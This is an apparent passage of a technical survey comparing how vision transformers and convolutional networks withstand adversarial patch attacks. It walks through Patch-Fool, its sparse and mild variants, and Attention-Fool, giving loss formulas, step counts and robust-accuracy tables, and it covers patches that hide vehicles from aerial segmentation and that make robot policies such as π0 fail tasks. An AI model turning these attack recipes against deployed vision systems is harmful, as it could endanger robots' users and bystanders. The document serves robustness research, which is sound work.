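| All three | 48.6% |
| CutMix | 49.1% |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 52.4% |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's score by 29.4 points, more than the whole gap between the two architectures. Bai and colleagues emphasise the best ResNet-50, which beat DeiT-S by 4.7 points, and by 5.6 when the attack could use ten patches. That comparison favours ResNet-50, because its result was the best from eight training recipes, while DeiT-S was trained with only one. With the same three augmentations, ResNet-50 scored 48.6% and DeiT-S 47.7%, which is effectively a tie.

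Bai and colleagues found no difference in patch vulnerability after matching the augmentation, whereas Gu and colleagues still found a large one after matching the training. CutMix probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gu and colleagues appear to have used the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe, which includes CutMix, for both of their networks. Their DeiT-small reached 79.85% accuracy, almost exactly the 79.9% that Bai and colleagues got with that recipe.

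The attacks are a more likely cause. An attacker with gradients can adjust every pixel in a token to suit the model's queries and keys. An attacker who combines textures and sees only outputs is unlikely to find such a precise pattern, and has to rely more on covering the object or adding misleading texture. CutMix prepares a network for that interference. The two results are therefore compatible, because similarly trained networks may do about equally well against a texture attack while the transformer is much weaker against an attacker who knows its weights. Running both attacks on the same trained pair would test this directly.

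### Newer backbones

There seems to be no controlled repeat of Gu and colleagues' experiment on the image classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute in scale is an undated follow-up by Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*. It applies the same token-selection attack to 10,000 images and many newer models, again with published weights. These are some of the robust accuracies for one token:

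| Model | Type | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer with windowed attention | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2-Base | Convolutional | 64.5% |
| ViT | Transformer | 59.5% |
| DeiT3-Large | Transformer | 55.3% |
| ResNet101-D | Convolutional | 54.5% |
| DeiT3-Base | Transformer | 44.9% |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 38.3% |
| DeiT3-Small | Transformer | 21.3% |

The paper still concludes that transformers built on separate tokens are far less robust than convolutional networks. Its table supports this poorly for a single token. The plain ViT scored below both ResNets in 2021 but now scores above them, and scores among the DeiT3 models alone differ by as much as 34 points. The conclusion is better supported for larger numbers of tokens, where the paper reports that convolutional networks are generally more robust.

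Joshi and colleagues also found that CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, were vulnerable even to attacks on a single token. Fine-tuning made them more robust, but still less so than the convolutional networks. OpenAI trained both ResNet and transformer versions of CLIP on the same image–caption pairs, so comparing them directly would at least hold the training data fixed.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) includes a better-matched pair of networks. It presents printable patches for vehicle roofs that hide the vehicle from a segmentation network in aerial images. The two networks share a decoder, but one has the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-T and the other has the transformer backbone Swin-T. The convolutional network was more vulnerable to white-box attacks with identical settings,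 which succeeded 15.2 percentage points more often than a control patch of the same size on ConvNeXt-T and 5.6 points more often on Swin-T.

That result comes from one run per network, and the first run against Swin-T had failed because of the optimiser. The loss in that run rose by 8% over 3,000 steps, while ConvNeXt-T's fell by 12%. Without a second attempt, Swin-T would have looked more robust than it was. Swin's attention is also local, unlike DeiT's.

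The patches also had to work on every vehicle, which limits how far their effect can spread. Shrestha and colleagues tested unrestricted patches on SegFormer-B0, another transformer. Patches fitted to single frames removed 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while a patch made for all vehicles removed 6.5%. A universal patch may therefore make little use of the long-range influence that distinguishes a transformer.

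Other recent results are harder to use for this comparison. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested patches from the *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) benchmark. The patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9% but ViT-B/16's only from 85.1% to 82.7%. Since the patches were optimised on three convolutional networks, the result mostly reflects how well they transfer to other models. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic patches, reports success rates from 40% to over 99% on transformers with different pre-training, including 65% on Meta's DINOv3, but it includes no convolutional network for comparison.

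The black-box attack in *STROKE* (2026) draws thin strokes, which are not quite a patch, over about 2% of the image. It fooled ConvNeXt-B on 99.6% of images, DeiT-B on 99.8% and Swin-B on 98.4%. These rates are too close to 100% to rank the models. The average number of queries varied more, at 592 for DeiT-B, 653 for ConvNeXt-B and 780 for Swin-B, but only 180 for the older convolutional network DenseNet-121.

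## Patch-Fool: an attack on one token, and when it favours each architecture

The white-box attacks described so far follow only the gradient of the classification loss, so they work in much the same way on either architecture. Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool (ICLR 2022) to exploit self-attention as well. The idea came partly from attacks on language models that replace one word with a synonym, since a token in an image plays a similar role to a word in a sentence. Fu and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the attack, and DeiT was more robust than ResNet against some of them.

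### How the attack works

Let X be the image's tokens, y the correct class and E the change to the pixels. The attack looks for the token p and the change E that maximise the loss

J(X + 1ₚ ⊙ E, y)

where 1ₚ is 1 for token p and 0 for all the others. The size of the change has no limit. The attack chooses p first and then optimises E.

To choose the token, it runs the unmodified image through the model and adds up the attention weight that each token receives. The score of token j in layer l is

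s(j, l) = Σ_h Σ_i a(l, h, i, j)

where a(l, h, i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j in head h. The attack takes the token with the highest score in layer 5, or the several highest if it may change more than one.

The loss then has two parts. One is the usual cross-entropy. The other is the attention that the chosen token p receives in the attacked image, which is the same sum as before but now over all layers:

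J = J_CE + α Σ_l J_attn(l), with J_attn(l) = Σ_h Σ_i a(l, h, i, p)

Fu and colleagues set α to 0.002.

The two parts can pull the pixels in opposite directions, because a change that attracts more attention may also make the correct class more probable. Patch-Fool deals with this by a method from multi-task learning called PCGrad. Write g for the gradient of the cross-entropy and g_l for the gradient of the attention term in layer l. If their dot product is positive, they agree, and the attack uses g_l as it is. Otherwise it subtracts the part of g_l that points against g:

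β_l = 0 if g · g_l > 0, otherwise (g · g_l) / ‖g‖²

δ = g + α Σ_l (g_l − β_l g)

For example, suppose only two numbers can change, with g = (1, 0) and g_l = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so β_l is −3 and the corrected attention gradient is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The correction removes the −3 that would have worked against misclassification and keeps the 4, which doesn't affect it.

Finally, the attack moves the pixels along δ for 250 steps using Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each pixel's step according to its past gradients. The step size starts at 0.2 and falls by 5% every ten steps.

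### The benchmark

Fu and colleagues attacked 2,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set, using the official pretrained DeiT and ResNet models. ResNets have no attention weights, so for them the attack chose the 16-pixel square with the largest average gradient. These are the robust accuracies when the attack maximises cross-entropy alone, which makes the loss the same for both architectures:

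| Model | 1 random token | 1 chosen token | 2 chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 4.01% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | 2.60% |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 6.25% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | 6.65% |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | 7.41% |

When Patch-Fool attacks one chosen token, accuracy falls to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Given their accuracy on clean images, the attack caused DeiT-S to misclassify about 92% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, compared with about 68% for ResNet-50.

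DeiT-B and ResNet-152 tie when the attacker changes one chosen token, since they are only half a point apart and each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. DeiT-B is clearly worse only when the attacker changes two tokens. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe DeiTs as consistently less robust than ResNets of similar complexity.

Choosing the token carefully rather than at random lowers the ResNets' accuracy by a further 7 to 10 points, and the DeiTs' by less than 3. This fits Gu and colleagues' maps, where ResNets had weak and strong positions and DeiTs were about equally vulnerable everywhere. Comparing the architectures only at random positions would therefore exaggerate the transformers' disadvantage against an attacker who can choose the position.

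Unlike Gu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues did not train the two families with the same settings. Their ResNet-50 classifies 76.15% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.79% for Gu and colleagues' ResNet-50. The difference in training probably doesn't explain why DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50, since it also did much worse when both were trained the same way.

However, training does affect how much accuracy a model keeps under attack. Du, Li and Xu (2024) reran Patch-Fool in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, using 2,500 images and randomly chosen tokens. DeiT-B kept 25.4% accuracy, while a ViT-B with the same basic design but a different training recipe kept only 12.2%. Their results for DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, 4.9% and 6.6%, are close to the original ones. They didn't test a convolutional network, so they reproduced only the transformer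 half of the comparison.

### How much the attention steps contribute

Fu and colleagues tested the attention term on DeiT-B, with one token attacked:

| Loss | Robust accuracy of DeiT-B |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 22.12% |
| Cross-entropy plus attention, conflicts removed | 18.95% |
| Cross-entropy plus attention, simply added | 63.46% |

DeiT-B starts at 81.90% accuracy, so an attack using cross-entropy alone removes about 60 points, compared with 63 for the full attack. An attacker can therefore do most of the damage with no information about the attention weights beyond what the ordinary gradient contains.

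Simply adding the two terms makes the attack much weaker. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor convergence, and the scale of the terms suggests a possible reason. If every token in DeiT-B gave all its attention to the attacked token, in all 12 heads of all 12 layers, the attention term would reach about 57 after being multiplied by 0.002. The cross-entropy of a model that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes is about 7. The optimiser can therefore increase the sum more by attracting attention than by causing an error. Removing conflicts prevents this, because the corrected attention gradients never point against g.

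The full Patch-Fool attack may have been no more effective against DeiT-S than cross-entropy alone. Fu and colleagues report a gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 of 16.31 points under the full attack and 17.75 points under cross-entropy alone. The attention term doesn't apply to ResNet-50, so DeiT-S seems to have been slightly more accurate under the full attack. Du and colleagues' figures also suggest that the attention term has a small effect. They kept α at 0.002 and got almost the same results with random tokens as Fu and colleagues got without the term.

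In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that the attention term in Patch-Fool's loss weakened the attack. They placed the patch in the top left corner and replaced Adam with gradient steps that have momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy under Patch-Fool's loss but only 16.8% under cross-entropy alone with momentum. They blame the weak gradients of attention weights after the softmax, so their own attack targets the attention logits before it.

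The choice of layer for scoring tokens also has a modest effect. DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was 21.0% to 24.0% with scores from layers 1 to 6, and 27.5% to 28.1% with scores from layers 7 to 12. Using the later layers is worse for the attacker than choosing a token at random. Fu and colleagues think that tokens in later layers have mixed in so much information from elsewhere that they no longer represent one part of the image. Accuracy with layer 5 was 21.03% in this test and 22.12% in the comparison of selection methods, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

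Attention may still be important to the attack. Cross-entropy gradients also pass through the attention weights, so an attack whose loss has no attention term may still increase attention. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence paper, still describes a patch attack as increasing the attention that other tokens give to the attacked one, which then steers the class token. Fu and colleagues' attention maps can't show whether this explanation is right. The maps for DeiT-S changed little under a whole-image attack and a great deal under Patch-Fool, but Patch-Fool's loss rewards that change. The same maps for an attack with cross-entropy alone would be more informative.

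### Changing only some of the pixels

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of pixels it can change. It gives each pixel a score and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores, learning the scores and the new pixel values together. Choosing the top k is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient, so the attack uses straight-through estimation, which skips that step when computing gradients and updates every score as if the choice were continuous.

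Fu and colleagues state the limit as a share of the whole image. In a 224-pixel image, 0.05% is about 25 pixels, or a tenth of one token, while 0.5% is about 250 of a token's 256 pixels. These are the robust accuracies when all the changed pixels are in one token:

| Pixels changed | Share of the token | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 68.99% | 57.01% | 72.96% | 58.57% |
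| 50 | 20% | 59.74% | 48.96% | 65.26% | 48.12% |
| 150 | 59% | 26.84% | 30.69% | 41.23% | 29.89% |
| 200 | 78% | 16.63% | 26.52% | 32.13% | 25.12% |
| 250 | 98% | 7.89% | 24.00% | 24.24% | 21.75% |

DeiT-S is 12 points ahead of ResNet-50 with 25 pixels changed and 16 points behind with 250. ResNet-50 overtakes it somewhere between 50 and 150 pixels. DeiT-B's lead over ResNet-152 also shrinks, from 14 points to 2.5, but DeiT-B stays ahead.

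Spreading the pixels out has the opposite effect to adding more of them to one token. With about 250 pixels in total, the results for the smaller pair are:

| Tokens that the attack may use | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
| 8 | 1.72% | 3.21% |
| 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 32 | 2.08% | 0.40% |
| 128 | 3.08% | 0.08% |
| All 196 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

DeiT-S overtakes ResNet-50 once the attack may use more than about 16 tokens. By then both models get nearly every image wrong, so this reversal matters much less in practice than the one in the previous table.

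Fu and colleagues attribute both reversals to perturbation density, the number of changed pixels per token. In their view, transformers are more vulnerable at high density and convolutional networks at low density. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in 2021 when they attacked five squares smaller than a token. The transformers were about as robust as the ResNets or more so, but they fell behind as the squares approached the size of a token.

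However, the density of changed pixels doesn't alone determine which model does better. DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.8 points (59.74% to 48.96%) when the attack changes 50 pixels in one token, but trails by 1.9 points (7.57% to 9.46%) when it changes 200 pixels over four tokens. Both attacks change about 20% of each attacked token. The total number of changed pixels and the size of the model also matter.

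The attack's search for pixels is also flawed. An attack that can use all 196 tokens could pick the same pixels as one limited to 32, so with a perfect search it would never do worse. But when the attack can change 25 pixels, ResNet-50's robust accuracy rises from 38.54% with 32 tokens to 49.20% with all 196. The search must be missing better pixels, and the 10.66-point difference is almost as large as some of the gaps between the architectures.

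*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how much the search method can matter in attacks that change a few pixels anywhere in an image. It compares a gradient method that accepts every step with a random search that keeps a change only if it helps the attack. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist the gradient method, that method failed on 75% to 84% of images and the random search on 35% to 61%. On an ImageNet transformer, XCiT, the gradient method did better, failing on 30.5% of images compared with 40.3% for the random search. Sparse Patch-Fool wasn't part of the comparison, but it also follows the gradient without checking whether each step helped. A stronger search might therefore change its scores for one architecture more than for the other.

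When an attack changes scattered pixels, which architecture is more robust depends on the attack. Joshi and colleagues attacked the 256 pixels that had the largest gradients at the start, and used the same pixels throughout. DeiT kept 4.65% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 13.95%. Sparse Patch-Fool, which spread about as many pixels over all the tokens, left DeiT-S with 3.57% and ResNet-50 with almost nothing. ResNet-50 probably did worse under Sparse Patch-Fool because that attack learns the pixel positions as it runs, although the two groups also used different weights. In Joshi and colleagues' test, a Wide ResNet kept 1.33%, less than any of the transformers.

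*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also found no advantage for transformers against sparse changes. It trained three networks to resist attacks on 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The transformer Swin-T kept 58.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for a small ResNet and 78.6% for ConvNeXt-T. This is weak evidence against the density rule because, as the paper notes, transformers do poorly on small datasets without pretraining.

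### Limiting the strength of the change

Mild Patch-Fool may change every pixel in the token, but only by a limited amount. In one version, each colour value may move by at most ε, and the attack cuts off anything larger after every step. These are the robust accuracies:

| Limit ε | DeiT-S, 1 token | ResNet-50, 1 token | DeiT-S, 4 tokens | ResNet-50, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% | 28.33% | 15.02% |
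| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% | 7.25% | 5.85% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% | 0.64% | 2.44% |
| 64/255 | 30.77% | 29.17% | 0.00% | 1.12% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% | 0.00% | 1.04% |

When the attack perturbs one token, DeiT-S leads by almost 16 points at 8/255 but trails by 10 at 128/255. When it perturbs four tokens, the order already changes between 16/255 and 32/255. As with density, the turning point depends on how much of the image the attacker controls.

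Raising the perturbation limit from 64/255 to no limit lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5 points but DeiT-S's by more than 24. This would make sense if a token needs a large change before it can dominate attention, since its attention weights rise steeply once its logits exceed those of the other tokens.

A second version limits the total size (L2 norm) of the change across all attacked tokens. DeiT-S leads by 12 points when this limit is 2, is about level at 4 and trails by 14 at 6. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that strength matters as well as density, with strong, dense changes favouring convolutional networks and weak or sparse ones favouring transformers.

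It isn't clear whether the tests of strength used the attention term. The example commands in the code that Fu and colleagues released switch it on for both variants, but the accuracies listed for the attack with no limit are identical to those for cross-entropy alone. The term contributes so little that including it shouldn't affect the pattern.

### Disagreement about weak patches

At 8/255, Gu and colleagues found the opposite order. Their attack on one token fooled both DeiT models more often than the ResNets they were paired with. Converting Fu and colleagues' robust accuracies to approximate fooling rates puts the two sets of results on the same scale:

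| Model | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 4.1% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% | 33% |
| DeiT-Ti | 11.2% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 37% |

All four models do worse in Fu and colleagues' test, but the ResNets do worse by a factor of more than ten. The choice of token could explain part of this, since ResNets are more sensitive to position. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because choosing the token lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 8 points in the attack with no limit.

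The difference in training is a more likely cause. Gu and colleagues trained their ResNets with the DeiT recipe, while Fu and colleagues used the official weights. Bai and colleagues had already found that the transformers' apparent advantage under weak whole-image attacks depended heavily on how the ResNet was trained, and the same may be true of weak patch attacks.

Joshi and colleagues' test with a limit of 1/255 supports the same conclusion. With five tokens attacked, ResNet-50 did much better than DeiT, although Fu and colleagues' rule would favour DeiT at such a low strength. Joshi and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had probably been better trained than the official version, was about as accurate as DeiT before the attack, whereas Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 started more than 3 points behind DeiT-S.

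Transformers may therefore be more robust to weak patches only when compared with ResNets that had older training. There is better evidence that small transformers are less robust than ResNets when the attacker can rewrite a whole token, because Gu and colleagues found the same result with matched training.

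## Attention-Fool: why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that Patch-Fool's attention term is weak because attention weights have small gradients. They say ordinary patch attacks have the same problem, so earlier studies probably overestimated how robust transformers are. Their attack, Attention-Fool, acts on the attention logits instead.

### Two routes for the gradient

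A patch can change the output of a self-attention head by changing the attention weights or by changing the values that they multiply. Let X be the table of token vectors, A the attention weights and W_V the projection that turns tokens into values. The head's output is A X W_V, and since A also depends on X, the product rule gives two terms:

∇(A X W_V) = [(∇A) X + A 1] W_V

where 1 is a matrix of ones. The term (∇A) X is the route through the weights, and A 1 is the route through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues divided the size of the weights term by the size of the values term and took the median over all tokens and heads. These are averages over 100 ImageNet images:

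| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| 11 | 0.428 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.104 |

In most layers, the weights term of the gradient is roughly 20 times smaller than the values term. An attack that follows the full gradient therefore treats the attention weights as almost constant and works mainly by changing the values.

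The ratio is much higher in the last layers, where the class token gathers most of its information, so the route through the attention weights is not negligible there. A median also doesn't show how large the largest cases are, and an attack may need only a few heads. Lovisotto and colleagues note that the ViTs, which tend to have larger ratios in the late layers than the DeiTs, were also easier to fool.

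The ratio isn't specific to a patch, either. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so A 1 equals 1 everywhere, which describes a shift of all the tokens together. For a single attacked token, let w be the weight that another token gives it, v its value, and u the weighted average of the remaining values. The other token receives wv + (1 − w)u. A small change dz in the logit and dv in the value alters this by

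w(1 − w)(v − u) dz + w dv

Both gradient terms contain w, the attacked token's attention weight, so the gradients through the values and through the attention weights are both weak while w is only 0.5%. The softmax weakens the gradient through the attention weights relative to the gradient through the values only as w approaches 1.

A gradient attack may have a bigger problem at the start, when the slope doesn't indicate how steep it will become. The slope, w(1 − w), is about 0.005 when the logits are equal and 0.25, or 50 times as large, when the attacked token has half the weight. At that point, each change to the value also has about 100 times its original effect. An attack that takes small steps has to cross the flat part before the gradient reflects either increase.

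### When one key can capture every query

Small gradients would hardly matter if a patch couldn't change the attention weights much. To find out when it can, Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention layer. Its tokens are random vectors with d entries, each with mean μ and variance 1. A token's query is its vector times −s, and its key is the vector times s, so s stands in for the size of the projection weights. The attacker may change each entry of one token by at most ε. The attack succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token's key a weight of 0.99 or more.

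The attack subtracts ε from every entry of the token. The smallest ε that succeeds gets smaller as s, d or μ grows. The algebra shows why. For another token with entries x₁ to x_d, the attacked key's logit changes by

s² ε (x₁ + … + x_d) / √d

The sum in brackets has mean dμ and standard deviation √d, so the logit rises by s²εμ√d on average, with a standard deviation of s²ε. If s, μ and ε are all 1, the rise is 8 ± 1 with 64 dimensions and 16 ± 1 with 256. Doubling s quadruples the rise. If μ is 0 instead, the change is 0 ± 1, so the logit rises for about half of the queries and falls for the rest.

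Lovisotto and colleagues explain the effect of the mean in terms of clusters. In each dimension, the centre of the queries is 2s|μ| away from the centre of the keys, while the spread within each group stays at s, so a larger mean separates the two groups. A key that moves towards a distant, compact cluster of queries becomes more similar to all of them at once, whereas a key in the middle of the queries can approach some only by moving away from others. Judging by the formula, though, the separation doesn't seem essential, because a dot product increases along any direction the queries share, even if the keys lie in that direction too.

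Trained transformers probably meet all three conditions. Each attention head in the base-size models has 64 dimensions. The normalisation layers before attention learn a shift as well as a scale, so their outputs need not have zero mean, and many implementations add separate constants to the queries and keys, which has a similar effect. To check the projection weights, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the product of the query and key projections. This is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

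| Layer | Untrained base-size model | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training increases the largest singular value by a factor of 4 to more than 200. The trained layers therefore strongly amplify at least one direction, but a patch may not be able to push a token along it. The values also don't predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-B's are three to eight times as large as ViT-B's, yet DeiT-B was much harder to fool.

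### A loss on the logits

Attention-Fool adds a term to the cross-entropy that rewards high logits for the attacked token. For head h in layer l, let B(h, l) be the table of logits, with one row per query and one column per key. If i is the attacked token and n the number of queries, the score for that head is its average logit:

L(h, l) = (1/n) Σ_j B(h, l)[j, i]

This score has a constant slope with respect to a logit, however little attention the token has so far. A loss on the attention weights has the slope w(1 − w), which is tiny at the start because the token's weight w is close to zero. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses logits instead of weights for the same reason in its attack on object detectors.

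The attack then combines the scores of all heads and layers with a smooth maximum:

L = log Σ_l Σ_h exp L(h, l)

A plain average would favour small changes to many heads over capturing a few heads completely. Suppose two heads each have a score of 0. Raising one to 2 gives a smooth maximum of 2.13, while raising both to 1 gives 1.69. The average is 1 in both cases.

Typical query and key lengths differ between heads, so the heads' raw logits aren't comparable. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore divide each head's queries and keys by their respective average lengths before computing the logits for the loss. The attack depends on this step. Cross-entropy with momentum cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1%, but adding the attention loss without normalisation left it at 81.6%. Unnormalised logits can probably grow large enough to outweigh the cross-entropy, as Patch-Fool's attention term seems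 to do when the attack simply adds it.

The smooth maximum matters less. Replacing it with an average lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 19.3% to 17.5% and raised the accuracy of ViT-B-384, a ViT-B for 384-pixel images, from 2.5% to 3.5%. One likely reason is that, after normalisation, a query and a key of average length have a logit of at most 1/√64, or 0.125. At that size, the smooth maximum behaves almost like an average, unless the attacked key becomes much longer than the others. Using only the highest score made the attack much weaker, leaving DeiT-B with 58.5% accuracy and ViT-B-384 with 59.7%.

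Restricting the loss to one layer usually weakened the attack too, and the best layer varied by model. Targeting layer 1 worked best against ViT-B, reducing its accuracy to 0.0%, but left DeiT-B with 36.3%. Layer 8 worked best against DeiT-B, reducing its accuracy to 18.4%.

A second version of the loss uses only the class token's query, since the final classifier uses only that token. The score for each head is then B(h, l)[c, i], where c is the class token, instead of the average over queries. The rest of the loss stays the same.

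### Results with a patch in the corner

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, using published weights. Each attack took 250 gradient steps, starting at 8/255 and shrinking over time. These are the robust accuracies, where the last two columns add an attention loss to cross-entropy with momentum:

| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with momentum | Plus all-query loss | Plus class-token loss |
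|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

The clearest gain is on ViT-B-384, where the class-token loss cuts accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. The patch covers only 0.17% of that model's larger input. On DeiT-B-384, the same loss lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error of each accuracy figure (about 1.6 points). The all-query loss makes the attack on DeiT-B slightly weaker.

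On the DeiTs, momentum helped the attack much more than the class-token loss did. Adding momentum to plain cross-entropy lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by 19.2 points, while adding the class-token loss lowered it by 2.3. The two were about equally effective on ViT-B (3.1% accuracy with momentum, 2.6% with the class-token loss) and ViT-B-384 (13.2% and 13.0%). Momentum adds no information about attention, so much of the weakness of the ordinary attack came from its optimiser. The ViT results support the claim that cross-entropy gradients make poor use of the attention weights, but the DeiT results support it much less.

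The attention losses also gave no consistent advantage in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. With momentum, adding the class-token loss raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B, but lowered it from 23.8% to 22.4% on ViT-B-384. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero when the attacker minimises it but has no upper limit when the attacker maximises it, as in untargeted attacks. They tested only one target class.

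Patch-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, was weaker still, leaving ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, DeiT-B with 57.3% and ResNet50 with 70.8%. So although small gradients hinder the attack, they still work better than no gradients.

The attack is also more effective when the patch covers a whole token. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the token, accuracy under the class-token attack rose from 0.1% to 50.1% for ViT-B and from 13.1% to 65.3% for DeiT-B.

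### Corner placement and the comparison with Patch-Fool

ResNet50 keeps 49.0% accuracy in the corner test, more than any of the transformers. But a corner is where a patch reaches the fewest units in a convolutional network. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the experiment with the patch in the centre. The attacks use momentum, with the class-token loss for the transformers:

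| Model | Patch in the corner | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B-384 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-T | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 40.6% | 45.9% |

ResNet50 loses about 18 more points when the patch is in the centre, while most of the transformers hardly change. This agrees with the position maps from Gu and colleagues. The central patch shrinks ResNet50's lead over DeiT-B from 36 points to 19. About half of the remaining lead arises because the attack on DeiT-B is tailored to transformers. Under cross-entropy with momentum, which applies equally to both models, the lead in the centre is 10 points (31.1% to 20.9%).

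DeiT-B-384 is more robust than ResNet50 when the patch is in the centre, but its input is larger, so the patch covers a third as much of the image. The four transformers with the same input size as ResNet50 are less robust than it at both positions. However, none of them matches ResNet50 in model size, as DeiT-S would have, and the networks were trained with different recipes. These results show how fragile particular transformers are, but Gu and colleagues' matched pairs are stronger evidence of how much the architecture contributes.

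Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison with Patch-Fool isolates the loss. They replaced Adam and removed Patch-Fool's method for choosing a token, since their own attack uses a fixed position. This is useful for testing the argument about small gradients, but it doesn't show how the two complete attacks compare. DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy in this comparison but only 18.95% in Fu and colleagues' own test of the full attack, which is much closer to Attention-Fool's 13.1%.

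The two methods can also work together, because Attention-Fool sets the patch's contents and Patch-Fool's scores determine its position. *ViTGuard* (2024), which proposes a detector for adversarial images, combined them this way to produce some of its test attacks.

### How much attention a patch captures in robot policies

Lovisotto and colleagues illustrate attention hijacking with plots of selected heads, and note that some attacks succeed with only minor changes to the attention in the last layer. Studies of vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, have measured hijacking more directly. These models turn the image and the words into tokens, so researchers can check which part of the image a given word attends to. None of these measurements includes a convolutional network for comparison.

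*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0, a model that generates movements by removing noise in ten steps. The patch is 32 pixels wide, covers about 2% of the wrist-camera image and stays the same for every task. Tae and Lee optimised it only to change the first noise-removal step, with no attention term in the loss. The patch made π0 fail almost all the simulated tasks it could otherwise complete.

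For one task that involved picking up a bowl, Tae and Lee measured how attention from the word "bowl" was distributed across the 256 image tokens from the camera. The patch region contains 3.5% of those tokens. It received 1.7% of the attention in the clean run and 28% to 33% in the first three steps of the attacked run, averaged over layers and heads.

That is a large increase, but about 70% of the attention still went elsewhere. If the nine tokens in the region (3.5% of 256) had equal logits, and so did all the others, a logit lead of about 2.5 would give the region a 30% share. The artificial layer required at least 99% of the attention from nearly every query. Because the measured share is an average, some individual heads may have come much closer to 99%. The measurement also covers only one word in one task and has no random patch as a control.

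High attention on a region isn't proof of an attack. In *RECLAIM*, a defence for robots, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the gripper and the objects in the task also attract attention. Tae and Lee placed their patch over the gripper, but the same region received less than its even share of attention in the clean run, so the gripper alone doesn't explain the increase.

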